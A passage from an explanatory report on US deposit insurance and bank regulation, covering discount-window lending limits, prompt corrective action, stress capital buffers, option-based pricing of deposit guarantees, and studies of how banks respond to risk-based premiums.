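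Routine borrowing has not become a problem, probably because banks still fear how it would look. Almost 40 percent of the domestic banks in a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service said supervisors' disapproval made them reluctant to borrow. In March 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the discount window underused, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform*. The 2002 design combined a high price with a check on soundness, but the high price is gone, so the rating and capital requirements are now the main formal restraint on who borrows.

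### The 1991 limits on lending to weak banks

In the 1980s the Federal Reserve lent for long periods to some banks that failed anyway. The loans gave uninsured depositors time to withdraw, which increased the FDIC's losses. In 1991, a decade before the reform, Congress limited Federal Reserve lending to weak banks in the same law that required risk-based premiums. The Federal Reserve put the limits into Regulation A, its rule on loans to banks.

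A Reserve Bank can normally lend to an undercapitalized bank for no more than 60 days in any 120. It can lend for longer if the Federal Reserve's chair or the head of the bank's main regulator certifies in writing that the bank is viable. A bank is viable if the official does not expect it to become critically undercapitalized, the lowest capital category, or to go into receivership, in which the FDIC takes over a failed bank. Each certificate allows another 60 days of lending. If the bank is critically undercapitalized, the Reserve Bank can lend to it for no more than five days after it fell into that category.

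A Reserve Bank can exceed either of these limits after consulting the Board of Governors. Their main effect is to make another official share responsibility for continuing to lend. If lending to a critically undercapitalized bank beyond the five days increases the FDIC's loss, the Board may also have to pay part of the increase, which it then collects from the Reserve Banks. As of 2002, according to the Federal Register, the Board had never had to pay.

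Regulation A also counts a bank with a composite rating of 5 as undercapitalized, whatever its capital ratios. If examiners give a bank a 5 because they expect large losses that its accounts do not yet show, the 60-day limit applies even if the bank reports twice the capital it needs. A bank rated 4 with adequate capital can borrow only secondary credit, but Regulation A sets no fixed limit on how many days it can do so.

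### Prompt corrective action and brokered deposits

The capital categories come from another part of the 1991 law, a system called prompt corrective action. During the 1980s regulators often let failing banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded by imposing heavier restrictions at each lower level of capital, so that regulators would have to act before a bank's capital ran out.

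The two main measures are the leverage ratio and common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safe assets at less than their full value. The table omits two other ratios that work similarly. A bank has to meet the standard on every measure to stay in a category.

| Category | Common equity | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 6.5% | At least 5% | None |
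| Adequately capitalized | At least 4.5% | At least 4% | Needs FDIC permission to take brokered deposits; limits on the interest it pays depositors |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | No dividends or brokered deposits; limits on growth; must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulator must also do more, such as make the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
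| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) | Receivership or a similar takeover within 90 days, unless the regulator and the FDIC agree on something better |

The limits on brokered deposits apply first because these deposits can keep a weak bank growing. A broker can collect insured money from across the country in a few days, and a bank close to failure could use it to make risky investments in the hope of recovering. The cap on deposit interest stops the bank from attracting the same money directly by paying much higher rates than other banks.

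But a bank that relies on brokered deposits can lose them while it is still solvent. If it can't replace them, it has to shrink, possibly by selling loans at a loss. The FDIC can reduce this risk by giving an adequately capitalized bank a waiver to keep accepting brokered deposits.

Ratings can affect a bank's category too. Regulators usually issue a formal enforcement order to a bank rated 4 or 5. If the order requires the bank to maintain a particular level of capital, the bank no longer counts as well capitalized, however high its ratios are. Regulators can also move a bank down a category if they find it in an unsafe condition, or if it has not corrected a poor grade for assets, management, earnings or liquidity. They must first give the bank notice and a chance to respond, and they cannot use this power to move it into the critical category.

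This gives examiners some influence over a system based on accounting figures, which can be slow to show trouble. Capital ratios fall only when a bank recognizes its losses, and accounting rules often let it wait. The Congressional Research Service points out that the three large banks that failed in the spring of 2023 all counted as well capitalized until they failed.

### Stress tests and the stress capital buffer

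The Federal Reserve stress-tests banking companies with at least $100 billion of assets, the largest every year and some of the others every second year. It uses its own models to project each company's capital over nine quarters in a hypothetical recession that includes high unemployment and falling property prices.

No company passes or fails in the ordinary sense. The results set its stress capital buffer, which is extra capital on top of the 4.5 percent minimum for common equity:

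Stress capital buffer = fall in the common equity ratio + planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher

The fall runs from the start of the test to the lowest point in the imagined recession. Planned dividends are four quarters of common stock dividends, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets.

For example, a company might have $200 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the test its common equity ratio falls from 12 percent to 9.3 percent, a drop of 2.7 percentage points, and it plans dividends worth 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 3.2 percent. Added to the minimum, that makes 7.7 percent, or $15.4 billion of common equity. (The most systemically important banks have to add a surcharge.)

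The company can let its capital fall below 7.7 percent, but it then has to limit dividends, share buybacks and executives' discretionary bonuses to a percentage of its recent earnings.

| Common equity ratio | Most it can pay out |
|---|---|
| Above 7.7% | No limit from the buffer |
| Above 6.9%, up to 7.7% | 60% of recent earnings |
| Above 6.1%, up to 6.9% | 40% |
| Above 5.3%, up to 6.1% | 20% |
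| 5.3% or less | Nothing |

The buffer applies to the parent company and does not determine whether its bank can borrow from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve lends to the bank through the discount window and considers the bank's own rating and capital. A company with a ratio of 7 percent would have to restrict its dividends, but its bank could still be well capitalized, hold a rating of 2 and get primary credit without explaining why it needs the loan. In 2009, by contrast, the government was prepared to supply capital to companies that fell short in a stress test. Today a bad result mainly reduces payouts to shareholders, which keeps more capital in the company and helps prevent the need for a rescue.

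Banks have complained for years that the buffer changes too much from one test to the next, and that the Federal Reserve kept its models largely secret. Banking groups sued over the secrecy in December 2024. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging the projected falls in capital from two consecutive tests and giving companies until January instead of October to meet a new buffer.

If the company in the example had had a fall of only 1.7 points in the previous test, its buffer would have been the minimum of 2.5 percent. The new test would raise the buffer to 3.2 percent without averaging but only to 2.7 percent with it, a difference of $1 billion in the capital the company needed. Averaging would also delay the full effect of a real increase in risk.

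In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and each year's hypothetical recession for public comment before using them. Outsiders could then find mistakes, and companies could plan their capital better. But companies could also choose assets whose risk the models underestimate, which would improve their results without making them safer. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the proposal and thought it would weaken the tests.

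In February 2026 the Federal Reserve approved the scenario for that year's stress test, but it voted to keep companies' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models. The 2026 test still gave the public new estimates of losses.

### A bank downgraded from 3 to 4

A hypothetical bank shows how these rules work together. It has $5 billion of assets and meets every standard for a well-capitalized bank. It relies on $300 million of brokered deposits and has pledged five-year commercial property loans with a market value of $400 million at the discount window. After finding that many of the bank's borrowers are in trouble, examiners lower its composite rating from 3 to 4.

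| | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | What causes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance premium | 12 basis points | At least 18 | The rating |
| Discount window program | Primary credit | Secondary credit | The rating, unless the bank has clearly improved |
| Interest on a loan | 4.0% | 4.5% | The change of program |
| Length of a loan | Up to 90 days | Usually overnight | The change of program |
| Use of a loan | Any | Backup funding, not growth | The change of program |
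| Borrowing limit on its pledged loans | $300 million | Perhaps $260 million | A larger deduction from their value |
| Routine daylight overdrafts | Yes | Generally no | The rating |
| Brokered deposits | No restriction | Only with an FDIC waiver | An enforcement order that sets a capital level |
| Interest paid to depositors | No cap | Capped | The same order |
| New directors and senior executives | No special notice | Advance notice to the regulator | The rating |
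| Severance pay for executives | Few restrictions | Mostly prohibited without approval | The rating |

The $260 million figure is based on the assumption that the Reserve Bank lends 65 percent of the loans' value instead of 75 percent. If the bank had pledged Treasury bonds, the downgrade would not have reduced what it could borrow against them.

Some privileges do not change because the bank had already lost them. For example, its rating of 3 had already kept its parent company from having "well managed" status. The bank's reported capital ratios don't change either, and it is too small for the Federal Reserve's stress test.

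The higher interest rate hardly matters, since borrowing $200 million for 30 days costs only about $83,000 more at the secondary rate. Losing the brokered deposits could be much worse. If the FDIC refuses a waiver, the bank has to replace $300 million as those deposits mature, but it can borrow at most $260 million against its pledged loans, usually for only one night at a time. The Reserve Bank could decline to renew the loan on any day. The bank would probably have to shrink by selling assets to buyers who knew it needed to sell quickly.

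A further downgrade to 5, the worst possible rating, would also subject the bank to the 60-day limit in Regulation A. The bank might then need a certificate of viability from an official whose examiners had just downgraded it.

### Where officials have a choice

The written rules can't show whether officials apply them under pressure, and they leave room for choice at almost every step. The FDIC can grant a waiver for brokered deposits. A regulator can certify that a weak bank is viable, or decide what capital level to put in an enforcement order. Each Reserve Bank makes its own lending decisions, and Bowman has said these may differ even for similar borrowers with similar collateral. *Fed's Jefferson* (Campbell, 2026) reports that efforts to modernize the discount window were still under way in September 2026.

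Outsiders have little chance of checking these decisions as they happen. The Federal Reserve publishes borrowers' names and loan terms only after two years, and supervisors keep the ratings secret.

Examiners also have discretion over the rating. They know that moving a bank from 3 to 4 will usually end its access to primary credit, and they may be most reluctant to do this during a run, when the bank needs the money most. First Republic, which failed in 2023, could still get primary credit until the FDIC lowered its rating three days before the failure. By then it had borrowed $109 billion. The Federal Reserve could lend that much under its eligibility rule because the bank's official rating was still good enough.

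## What economic theory says about charging for a public guarantee

US regulators set premiums and conditions using formulas, cutoffs and considerable judgment, whereas economic theory starts with how much the guarantee is worth to the bank. A bank that always paid that amount could not profit by shifting losses to the insurer. Most of the theory since the 1970s uses models to explain why insurers find it hard to charge such a premium. *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1998) points out that all of these models simplify banks heavily. The theory can therefore show why an arrangement might fail, but not how badly it would fail in practice.

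### The guarantee as an option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a later date. In *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, Merton (1977) showed that a deposit guarantee pays out in the same way. Ignoring interest, suppose a bank owes its insured depositors $95, and an auditor will value its assets in a year. If the assets are worth $103, the bank can repay its depositors and the insurer pays nothing. If they are worth $88, the insurer takes them over and adds the missing $7. In effect, the bank's owners have the right to sell the assets to the insurer for $95, and they benefit from it only when the assets are worth less than that.

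The standard formula for pricing options therefore gives the fair premium too. Laeven (2002), in *Bank Risk and Deposit Insurance*, sets it out. For a bank that pays no dividends, it is:

g = Φ(σ√T − h) − (V/D) × Φ(−h)

h = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

- g is the fair premium per dollar of insured deposits.
- V is the market value of the bank's assets today.
- D is the present value of the insured deposits, including the interest the bank has promised.
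- σ is volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly return on the assets.
- T is the number of years until the next audit.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The model assumes that asset values move without sudden jumps and that the insurer covers all of the bank's debt.

For example, say a bank has assets of $100, insured deposits with a present value of $95, and a year until the next audit. At 5 percent volatility, h is 1.051 and the insurer should charge a premium of 0.15845 − 0.15438, or about 0.41 percent of deposits ($0.39). At 10 percent volatility, h is 0.563 and the premium is 0.3217 − 0.3018, or about 1.99 percent of deposits ($1.89).

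The premium rises almost fivefold because failure becomes both likelier and more expensive. The chance that the assets will fall short of the deposits doubles, from 16 to 32 percent, and the average shortfall grows from 2.6 to 6.2 percent of deposits. (These odds are higher than the real ones, because the formula treats the assets as if they earned only the risk-free interest rate on average.)

If the insurer charges every bank a flat $0.39, owners who switch from 5 to 10 percent volatility get a guarantee worth $1.89 for the same price. They gain $1.50, or 30 percent of their $5 of equity, and the insurer loses the same amount. If the riskier assets were worth only $99, the guarantee would be worth $2.19, so the owners would still gain about $0.80, while the insurer would lose about $1.80. With a fair premium, the owners would be indifferent between the two $100 portfolios and would turn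 down the one worth $99.

Capital also reduces the value of the guarantee. US banks hold capital of around 9.5 percent of assets on average, according to Acker and Jacewitz in *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*. The table shows the value of the guarantee per $100 of assets, with the fair premium as a percentage of deposits in brackets.

| Volatility | Equity of $5 | Equity of $9.50 |
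|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.39 (0.41%) | $0.04 (0.045%) |
| 10% | $1.89 (1.99%) | $0.79 (0.88%) |

With more equity, the owners still gain from doubling the volatility, but only $0.75. The fair premium also varies far more than actual US premiums. Acker and Jacewitz put those premiums, including adjustments for how a bank funds itself, at 0.025 to 0.42 percent of a somewhat broader base.

An insurer can't look up the volatility of a bank's assets, so Laeven estimated it from share prices for 144 listed banks in 14 economies between 1991 and 1998. The premiums that the model implied were higher in countries that had banking crises, and they were of some use in predicting which banks would get into trouble. The model therefore seems to capture real differences in risk, at least for banks whose shares trade, but those differences can change quickly. When Acker and Jacewitz applied the same method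 to four stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value, the estimated cost of a guarantee jumped for most of them during the bank runs of March 2023.

### When the bank knows more than the insurer

Suppose that only the bank knows its own volatility. The insurer could offer two contracts and hope that each bank's choice would reveal its risk:

- Hold equity of $9.50 and pay $0.04.
- Hold equity of $5 and pay $1.89.

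The contract with more equity is fairly priced for a safe bank, and the one with less equity is fairly priced for a risky bank. But a risky bank would also choose the contract with more equity, because it would pay $0.04 for a guarantee worth $0.79. Requiring still more equity would shrink this $0.75 gain but never eliminate it. If equity costs a bank no more than deposits do, the insurer can get the risky bank to choose the contract with less equity only by charging at least $0.75 less than the guarantee under that contract is worth.

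*Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor, 1992) proves that in a competitive, deregulated banking market, no insurer can set premiums that both reflect risk and lead banks to report their risk truthfully, unless banks receive a subsidy linked to their deposits. The one exception is an insurer that is less averse to risk than anyone else in the economy. The result does not depend on using capital to sort the banks. The paper concludes that deregulation and fair pricing conflict. Laeven adds that limits on new banks could replace an explicit subsidy, since they let existing banks earn more than they would under full competition.

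That result depends on banks having no business reason to want deposits. *Fair pricing of deposit insurance* (Freixas and Rochet, 1995) shows that fair pricing becomes possible when they do have one. Suppose each dollar of deposits earns the bank one cent, perhaps because it can sell depositors other services. The insurer requires any bank that claims to be safe to hold $20 of equity, and charges it almost nothing. A risky bank that accepted these terms would get a guarantee worth $0.04 but lose $0.15 of profit on the $15 of deposits it could no longer take. The risky bank is better off paying $1.89 and keeping the deposits, so the safe and risky banks both pay a fair premium.

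Freixas and Rochet also argue that fair pricing is never desirable when banks know more than the insurer. In the example, the safe bank gives up $0.15 of useful business to prove that it is safe. If the insurer slightly subsidized the risky bank, it could require less equity from the safe one, and less business would be lost. But subsidized banks can take business from better ones. The best premiums differ from fair prices in order to balance these two losses.

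*Optimal Regulation of a Fully Insured Deposit Banking System* (Freixas and Gabillon, 1996) uses Merton's formula to work out the best policy when banks differ in the quality of their loans and raising money from taxpayers has a cost to society. If the regulator can see the quality of a bank's loans, the best policy is a fair premium and no capital requirement. If only the bank can see it, weak banks should pay a high premium and face no capital requirement, while strong banks accept a capital requirement in exchange for a lower premium. A strong bank loses little by accepting, because the guarantee is not worth much to it. The banking industry as a whole receives a subsidy.

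US premiums also fall as capital rises, but US rules put the tightest restrictions on the weakest banks. The model doesn't show that these restrictions are a mistake, because Freixas and Gabillon assume that banks cannot change the volatility of their loans. That assumption removes the moral hazard that capital rules exist largely to control.

An insurer could also separate risky banks from safe ones by varying how much it covers. Niinimäki (2003), in *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance under Adverse Selection*, gets fair premiums by covering risky banks in full and safe banks only in part. Presumably this works because a safe bank loses little without full coverage. But a safe bank's depositors would again have a reason to run. In the model, safe banks can also have full coverage only if the government can regulate deposit interest rates.

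### Risk chosen after the premium is set

These schemes help an insurer learn how risky a bank is, but the bank can become riskier afterwards. A bank with 5 percent volatility could pay its fair premium of $0.39 and then buy assets with 10 percent volatility. Its owners would gain $1.50 at the insurer's expense. Prescott (2002), in *Can Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Premiums Control Moral Hazard?*, therefore rejects the common view that risk-based premiums can control moral hazard. An insurer also needs tools such as examinations and payments that depend on how the bank's investments turn out.

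The example used to explain moral hazard, a bank that could invest safely or gamble, shows how such a payment works. The safe portfolio left the bank's owners $15 million. The gamble left them $32 million or nothing, an average of $16 million. Suppose the insurer can't see which they choose. A premium of $2 million charged in advance costs them the same either way, so they still gamble. If the insurer instead collects $3 million only when the portfolio returns $112 million, which the safe one never does, the gamble's average falls to $14.5 million and the owners choose the safe portfolio.

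The charge has to fall on banks that succeed, because a failed bank has no money to pay it. That makes it hard to use, since a high return may come from skill or luck, and taxing it would discourage good lending along with gambling. Examinations are more direct but happen only from time to time. Between examinations, a US bank that takes more risk can expect to pay more later, when its financial ratios or rating get worse. This deters the bank only if the risk shows up in the ratios or rating before the losses appear.

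### Failures that come together

A car insurer can charge each group of drivers roughly what it expects to pay in claims, because accidents are mostly independent and the yearly total is predictable. Bank failures, however, cluster in recessions. In a sample of 68 US banks between 1987 and 1996, Pennacchi found an average correlation of 37.5 percent between the market values of their capital. A deposit insurer that charges its expected losses will therefore make a little money in most years and lose a great deal in a few, when much of the economy is also losing money.

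Pennacchi (2009) argues in *Deposit Insurance* that a fair premium must exceed expected losses, because private investors demand extra compensation for losses that arrive in bad times. For example, if a five-year Treasury note pays 4 percent and a bank's uninsured note pays 6 percent, a fair charge for guaranteeing the bank's note is 2 percent a year. Part of that charge covers expected losses, and part compensates for the losses arriving in bad times.

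Merton's formula includes this compensation because it starts from the market value of the assets. An insurer that bases premiums only on average losses leaves it out, which favors banks with more exposure to the economy. The table applies Pennacchi's assumptions about returns to the bank with 5 percent volatility and $5 of equity. Investors expect a higher return from assets that do badly in recessions, so the second row describes a bank with more of this exposure.

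| Expected return above the risk-free rate | Insurer's expected loss | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.27% of deposits | 0.41% |
| 2 percentage points | 0.18% of deposits | 0.41% |

A bank that is more exposed to recessions looks safer on average because its assets usually earn more. An insurer that set premiums equal to expected losses would therefore charge it less, even though its failure is more likely to happen in a deep recession. *Deposit insurance, bank regulation, and financial system risks* (Pennacchi, 2006) shows in a formal model that such premiums still give banks a reason to take too much recession risk.

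Cheap insurance can also draw money into banks. In the five years to the end of 2004, when most banks paid no premium, balances in insured money market accounts grew by 16.4 percent a year while retail money market funds shrank by 3 percent a year. Pennacchi attributes the shift to the free insurance, which led securities firms to move customers' cash into banks. Very low interest rates after 2001 probably also contributed by reducing the returns the funds could pay.

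Each failure also costs the insurer more when banks fail together. Suppose two banks each owe $95 to insured depositors and each have a 2 percent chance of failing. If one fails alone, the other can buy its assets for $90 and the insurer loses $5. If both fail, no healthy bank is left to bid, the assets sell for only $80, and the insurer loses $15 on each. When the failures are independent, the insurer's expected loss is about $0.10 per bank. When the banks hold the same assets and always fail together, it is $0.30. An examiner who looked at only one of the banks would find the same risk in both cases.

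Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer (2010), in *Systemic risk and deposit insurance premiums*, analyze ways to include systemic risk in premiums. Richardson and Acharya (2009), in *Government Guarantees*, argue that premiums and capital requirements should depend on a bank's systemic risk rather than its individual risk. There is good reason to charge for more than the insurer's own losses, because a wave of failures also hurts borrowers and other banks, which make no claim on the insurance fund. Such premiums are difficult to set in practice because a bank's systemic risk depends partly on what other banks do. If competitors copied its loans, its premium would have to rise even though it had changed nothing.

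### Prices and gates with poor information

*How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply*, a paper on the FDIC's website, gives four reasons why actual premiums do not follow the market value of the guarantee: the FDIC puts banks into coarse risk categories, often subsidizes them, changes premiums infrequently and charges for average losses. Politics explains some of this. In a 1993 passage that Pennacchi quotes, the economist Joseph Stiglitz doubted that a government could charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho without complaints of unfairness. Markets routinely make such distinctions, but a government has to use simple rules that it can defend.

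A gate, which denies coverage to banks above a risk limit, suits simple rules better than risk-based premiums do. Suppose the insurer can tell only whether a bank's volatility is above or below 7.5 percent. It can't set a separate premium for each bank, but it can refuse to cover those above the limit. If it charges the rest 0.41 percent, a bank with $5 of equity can no longer gain $1.50 by moving from 5 to 10 percent volatility. The bank can still gain $0.69 by moving from 5 to 7.5 percent, so banks will tend to keep their volatility just below the limit. The insurer could protect itself by charging every covered bank 1.13 percent, the fair premium at the limit, but then the safest banks would overpay and might prefer to go without insurance.

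The St. Louis Fed's *Deposit Insurance Reform* explains that car insurers screen applicants, charge accident-prone drivers more and make every driver pay the first part of a loss. A bank's equity similarly absorbs the first part of the bank's losses, which is one reason to combine premiums with capital requirements.

The disadvantage of a gate is that a small error near the threshold can have a large effect. If the insurer overestimates a bank's volatility by 0.2 percentage points near the threshold, a fair premium rises by about $0.06. Under a gate, the same mistake can make the bank lose its whole guarantee, worth $1.07, and possibly cause a run. A bank near the threshold therefore has a strong reason to hide bad news or argue with its examiner, and the examiner has a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

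A gate also deters risk only if the bank believes the government will refuse to insure it. The gamble earned the bank's owners an average of $16 million with insurance and $11 million without it, while the safe portfolio earned them $15 million. If the owners and their depositors put the chance of refusal at p, the owners expect $16 million minus $5 million times p from the gamble. They choose the safe portfolio only if p is above 20 percent.

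That requirement is easy to meet for a small bank that the government can close without wider harm. For a large bank, the government may lose more by refusing to pay than by paying, even if its earlier threat to refuse was sincere. The 1991 US banking law was meant to make the threat believable by requiring the FDIC to handle failures at the lowest cost to its fund. But it also created the systemic risk exception, which lets the government protect uninsured creditors when a failure threatens the wider system. Using the exception requires the approval of two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president. These requirements raise p for most banks, but probably not for the largest.

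Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Deposit Insurance*, argue that limited, conditional protection can in theory be better than unconditional insurance or no insurance. They also find that regulation of insured banks has generally done little to limit the extra systemic risk that insurance creates. Conditions that look good in a model may therefore be too weak once legislators have written them into law and regulators have applied them.

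Governments can fail to enforce prices too. On February 27, 2009, the FDIC's board approved a one-time charge of 20 basis points to rebuild its fund. Banks protested, and according to Pennacchi the agency then proposed 10 basis points instead, on condition that Congress let it borrow more from the Treasury.

### Softening the cliff

An insurer can make a pass-or-fail condition less abrupt by acting earlier and in smaller steps. Under Merton's formula, the fair premium for insuring the bank with 5 percent volatility is 0.41 percent of deposits if the insurer audits it after a year, but only 0.019 percent for three months of insurance if the audit comes at the end of them. If the bank must either bring its equity back to 5 percent of assets or close at every quarterly audit, four quarters of insurance cost 0.076 percent, less than a fifth of the premium with a single yearly audit.

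Prompt corrective action follows the same logic, since having many steps makes each one matter less. But the calculation assumes that the audit finds the true value of the assets and that this value never jumps. A sudden loss, or the late discovery of an old one, can take a bank past several steps at once.

The benefit also disappears if regulators let weak banks keep operating. Laeven notes that governments are likely to give an undercapitalized bank more time, so a model with a yearly audit may underestimate the cost of the insurance. Pecchenino, in *Risk-based Deposit Insurance*, adds that reluctance to close failed banks strengthens the incentive to take risks.

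Continuous pricing also avoids a cliff, because the premium can rise a little with each small increase in risk. But the premium might then rise sharply in a recession, when banks can least afford it. *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles* (Pennacchi, 2002) describes a contract designed to prevent this. The insurer can update the rate often, yet keep it as stable as it likes by lengthening the contract's average maturity. For example, the insurer might divide a bank's coverage into twenty equal five-year slices and renew one every quarter at the current fair rate. If that rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, the bank's average rate would rise by only 0.08 points in the first quarter.

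The insurer need not lose money on such contracts, since it can charge extra at the start for the chance that the bank will get worse. But a stable rate gives a weaker warning. A bank that doubled its risk would keep paying the old rate on most of its coverage for years, which is the problem Prescott describes.

### What either instrument needs

Risk-based premiums and eligibility conditions both fail if the insurer learns of a risk only after the losses occur. For banks, examinations and market prices can help the insurer detect risk earlier. An insurer has much less information when losses are rare or have never happened, as with a state indemnity for harm from AI models.

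The charge has to depend on the firm's own choices. The gambling bank responded to the difference in cost between its two portfolios, not to the total it paid. If the FDIC raises every bank's premium because its fund is low, it collects more money but gives no bank a new reason to be careful. Pennacchi sees no basis in finance theory for tying premiums to the fund's balance, and Money and Banking's *The Future of Deposit Insurance* argued in 2023 for premiums that differ fairly between banks but stay steadier over the business cycle. Similarly, a gate works best when it tests something the firm can change, because the test gives a bank no reason to avoid gambling if it expects to fail whatever it does.

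When support depends on passing a test, the government also has to be willing to withhold it from a firm that fails, even when that firm is large and the economy is weak. Charging a risk-based premium takes less resolve, but the government must still be ready to collect the money in a bad year and to withdraw the guarantee from a firm that won't pay. If banks expect the government to waive the extra charge for risk whenever paying it would hurt them, the premium is in practice flat.

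## Whether banks change their behavior when premiums change

Premiums that rise with risk are meant to make banks take less risk. But banks can instead switch to funding that carries no charge, or make riskier loans to earn back what the premium costs. It is hard to tell how a higher premium affects a bank's behavior, because premiums usually rise when a bank is getting weaker, and weak banks behave differently anyway. The most useful studies look at the few cases where similar banks faced different premiums for reasons that had little to do with their own risk.

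### The years after 1993

Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian (1998), in *The impact of risk-based premiums on FDIC-insured institutions*, studied bank share prices in 1991 and 1992, when news kept changing the odds that Congress and the FDIC would adopt risk-based premiums. Shares in healthy, well-capitalized banks rose when the reform looked likelier and shares in risky banks fell, according to a summary in Shoukry's *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (2024). Investors evidently expected the reform to shift costs onto risky banks, but share prices don't show whether managers ran their banks differently afterward. The 1991 law that required risk-based premiums also introduced prompt corrective action, which put pressure on weak banks regardless of their premiums.

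*Risk-shifting behavior at commercial banks with different deposit insurance assessments* (2017) covers 1992 to 2008 and finds that banks shifted significantly less risk to the insurer once premiums depended on risk. Some incentive to shift risk remained, especially at banks with little capital or high premiums. Large banks did not shift more risk than small ones.

The premiums probably account for only part of the improvement. Most banks paid no premium for ten of those years. Prompt corrective action also began at about the same time as the new premiums, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects.

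### How well premiums picked out the banks that failed

Premiums can't reward safety unless they track risk. The failure rates given earlier show that the FDIC's broad categories rank banks roughly in order of risk. For small banks, the agency has also calculated an accuracy ratio for rankings of individual banks. The ratio is 1 if a formula ranks every bank that fails within three years as riskier than every bank that survives, and 0 if it does no better than chance. Garnett and colleagues report this ratio for the formula adopted in 2016 and the one it replaced.

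| Banks ranked at the end of | Older formula | 2016 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2007 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2008 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2009 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2010 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2011 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Given a random pair of banks, one that failed and one that survived, a formula with a ratio of 0.35 ranks the failed bank as riskier about 67 percent of the time. A formula with a ratio of 0.70 does so 85 percent of the time.

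The newer formula's results overstate its predictive accuracy, because the FDIC estimated it from bank data through 2011 and failures through 2014, including the failures it is tested on. The older formula came mostly from data that ended in 2005, so its results are a better guide to how a premium formula will do in a new crisis. It was least accurate at the end of 2006, when a higher premium might still have discouraged some bad lending. By 2009 it was very accurate, but the losses were already showing up in banks' accounts.

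The FDIC could not run the same test on large banks because too few had failed. It instead ranked them by its own judgment of their risk at the end of 2009, putting those that had failed or needed major government support at the bottom. With 2006 data, the measures in the current scorecard would have predicted this ranking more than twice as well as the measures they replaced. But the FDIC chose the scorecard measures because they predicted the ranking, so this test is also partly circular.

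### A premium gap between two insurance funds

The best evidence on behavior comes from the mid-1990s, when the FDIC's two insurance funds charged different premiums because one reached its legal target before the other. One fund mainly insured commercial banks, and the other mainly insured thrifts, savings institutions that specialized in home loans. Both funds had been short of money and had charged the same premiums. The bank fund reached its target in May 1995, so the FDIC cut premiums for that fund's members. The thrift fund lagged, partly because almost half of its premiums went toward other costs of the 1980s savings and loan crisis. For six quarters, until the end of 1996, the safest members of the thrift fund paid 23 basis points while the safest members of the bank fund paid 4 and then nothing.

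Shoukry compared 565 members of the thrift fund with 539 similar members of the bank fund, before and during the gap. The thrift-fund members reduced their deposits by about 1.2 percent of liabilities relative to the others. They replaced almost all of these deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which carried no premium. The switch lowered their premiums without making them safer. It may have increased the FDIC's potential losses, since the Home Loan Banks lend against collateral.

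They also held less cash and expanded their lending faster, which brought in more interest but left them less liquid. Institutions with deposits in both funds seem to have moved part of these deposits to the cheaper fund, despite rules meant to stop them.

Even after all this, the premium gap lowered the annual profits of thrift-fund members by about 16.5 basis points of assets compared with bank-fund members, a fifth of what they had been earning. Deposits funded roughly 84 percent of their assets, so a gap of 19 to 23 basis points would have cost them 16 to 19 basis points of assets before tax if they had avoided none of it. They apparently avoided very little.

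A thrift-fund member could not escape the higher premiums by becoming safer, so these responses show only what happens when insurance gets more expensive. But premiums also rose with risk at different rates in the two funds. In 1996 a well-capitalized institution whose rating fell from 2 to 4 would have paid 6 basis points more in the thrift fund and 17 more in the bank fund. Shoukry found that risky institutions were more likely to reduce their risk, and safe ones more likely to stay safe, when a change in risk would have made a larger difference to their premiums.

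The higher overall level of premiums pushed institutions toward riskier assets and funding exempt from premiums, while the steeper rise in premiums with risk made them safer. Raising every bank's premium by the same amount has only the first effect.

This is the strongest evidence that risk-based premiums reduce risk, but it has limits. More than 90 percent of each fund's members were in the best group, so the evidence on how weak institutions respond comes from a small minority. The gap lasted a year and a half, and a bad loan can take longer to show up in a rating or a balance sheet. Home mortgages also made up 46.5 percent of assets in the thrift-fund sample and 39.5 percent in the other, although Shoukry's statistical controls should account for much of that difference.

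### What happened when the FDIC charged for all borrowing

In April 2011 the FDIC began charging premiums on almost everything a bank owed, not just its domestic deposits. This removed the reason for the kind of switch the thrifts had made. *The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks' managed liabilities* (Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire, 2013) found that US banks moved back toward deposits, which rose from 66.7 percent of their assets in September 2010 to 72.6 percent at the end of 2011. At the five largest banks the share rose by almost 20 percentage points.

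The change also ended an easy source of profit for banks. The Federal Reserve was paying banks 0.25 percent interest on the reserves they kept there. Some large lenders, such as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, could not earn that rate. A bank could borrow from them overnight at 0.18 percent, leave the money at the Federal Reserve and keep the difference of 7 basis points. A premium of 10 basis points on the borrowed money turned that profit into a loss of 3 basis points.

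Banks responded by offering less for overnight money. The average rate on overnight loans between banks fell from 0.185 percent in the last quarter of 2010 to 0.093 percent in the second quarter of 2011. Kreicher and colleagues attribute 5 to 10 basis points of the fall in overnight rates to the new charge. The banks seem to have passed most of the charge on to their lenders.

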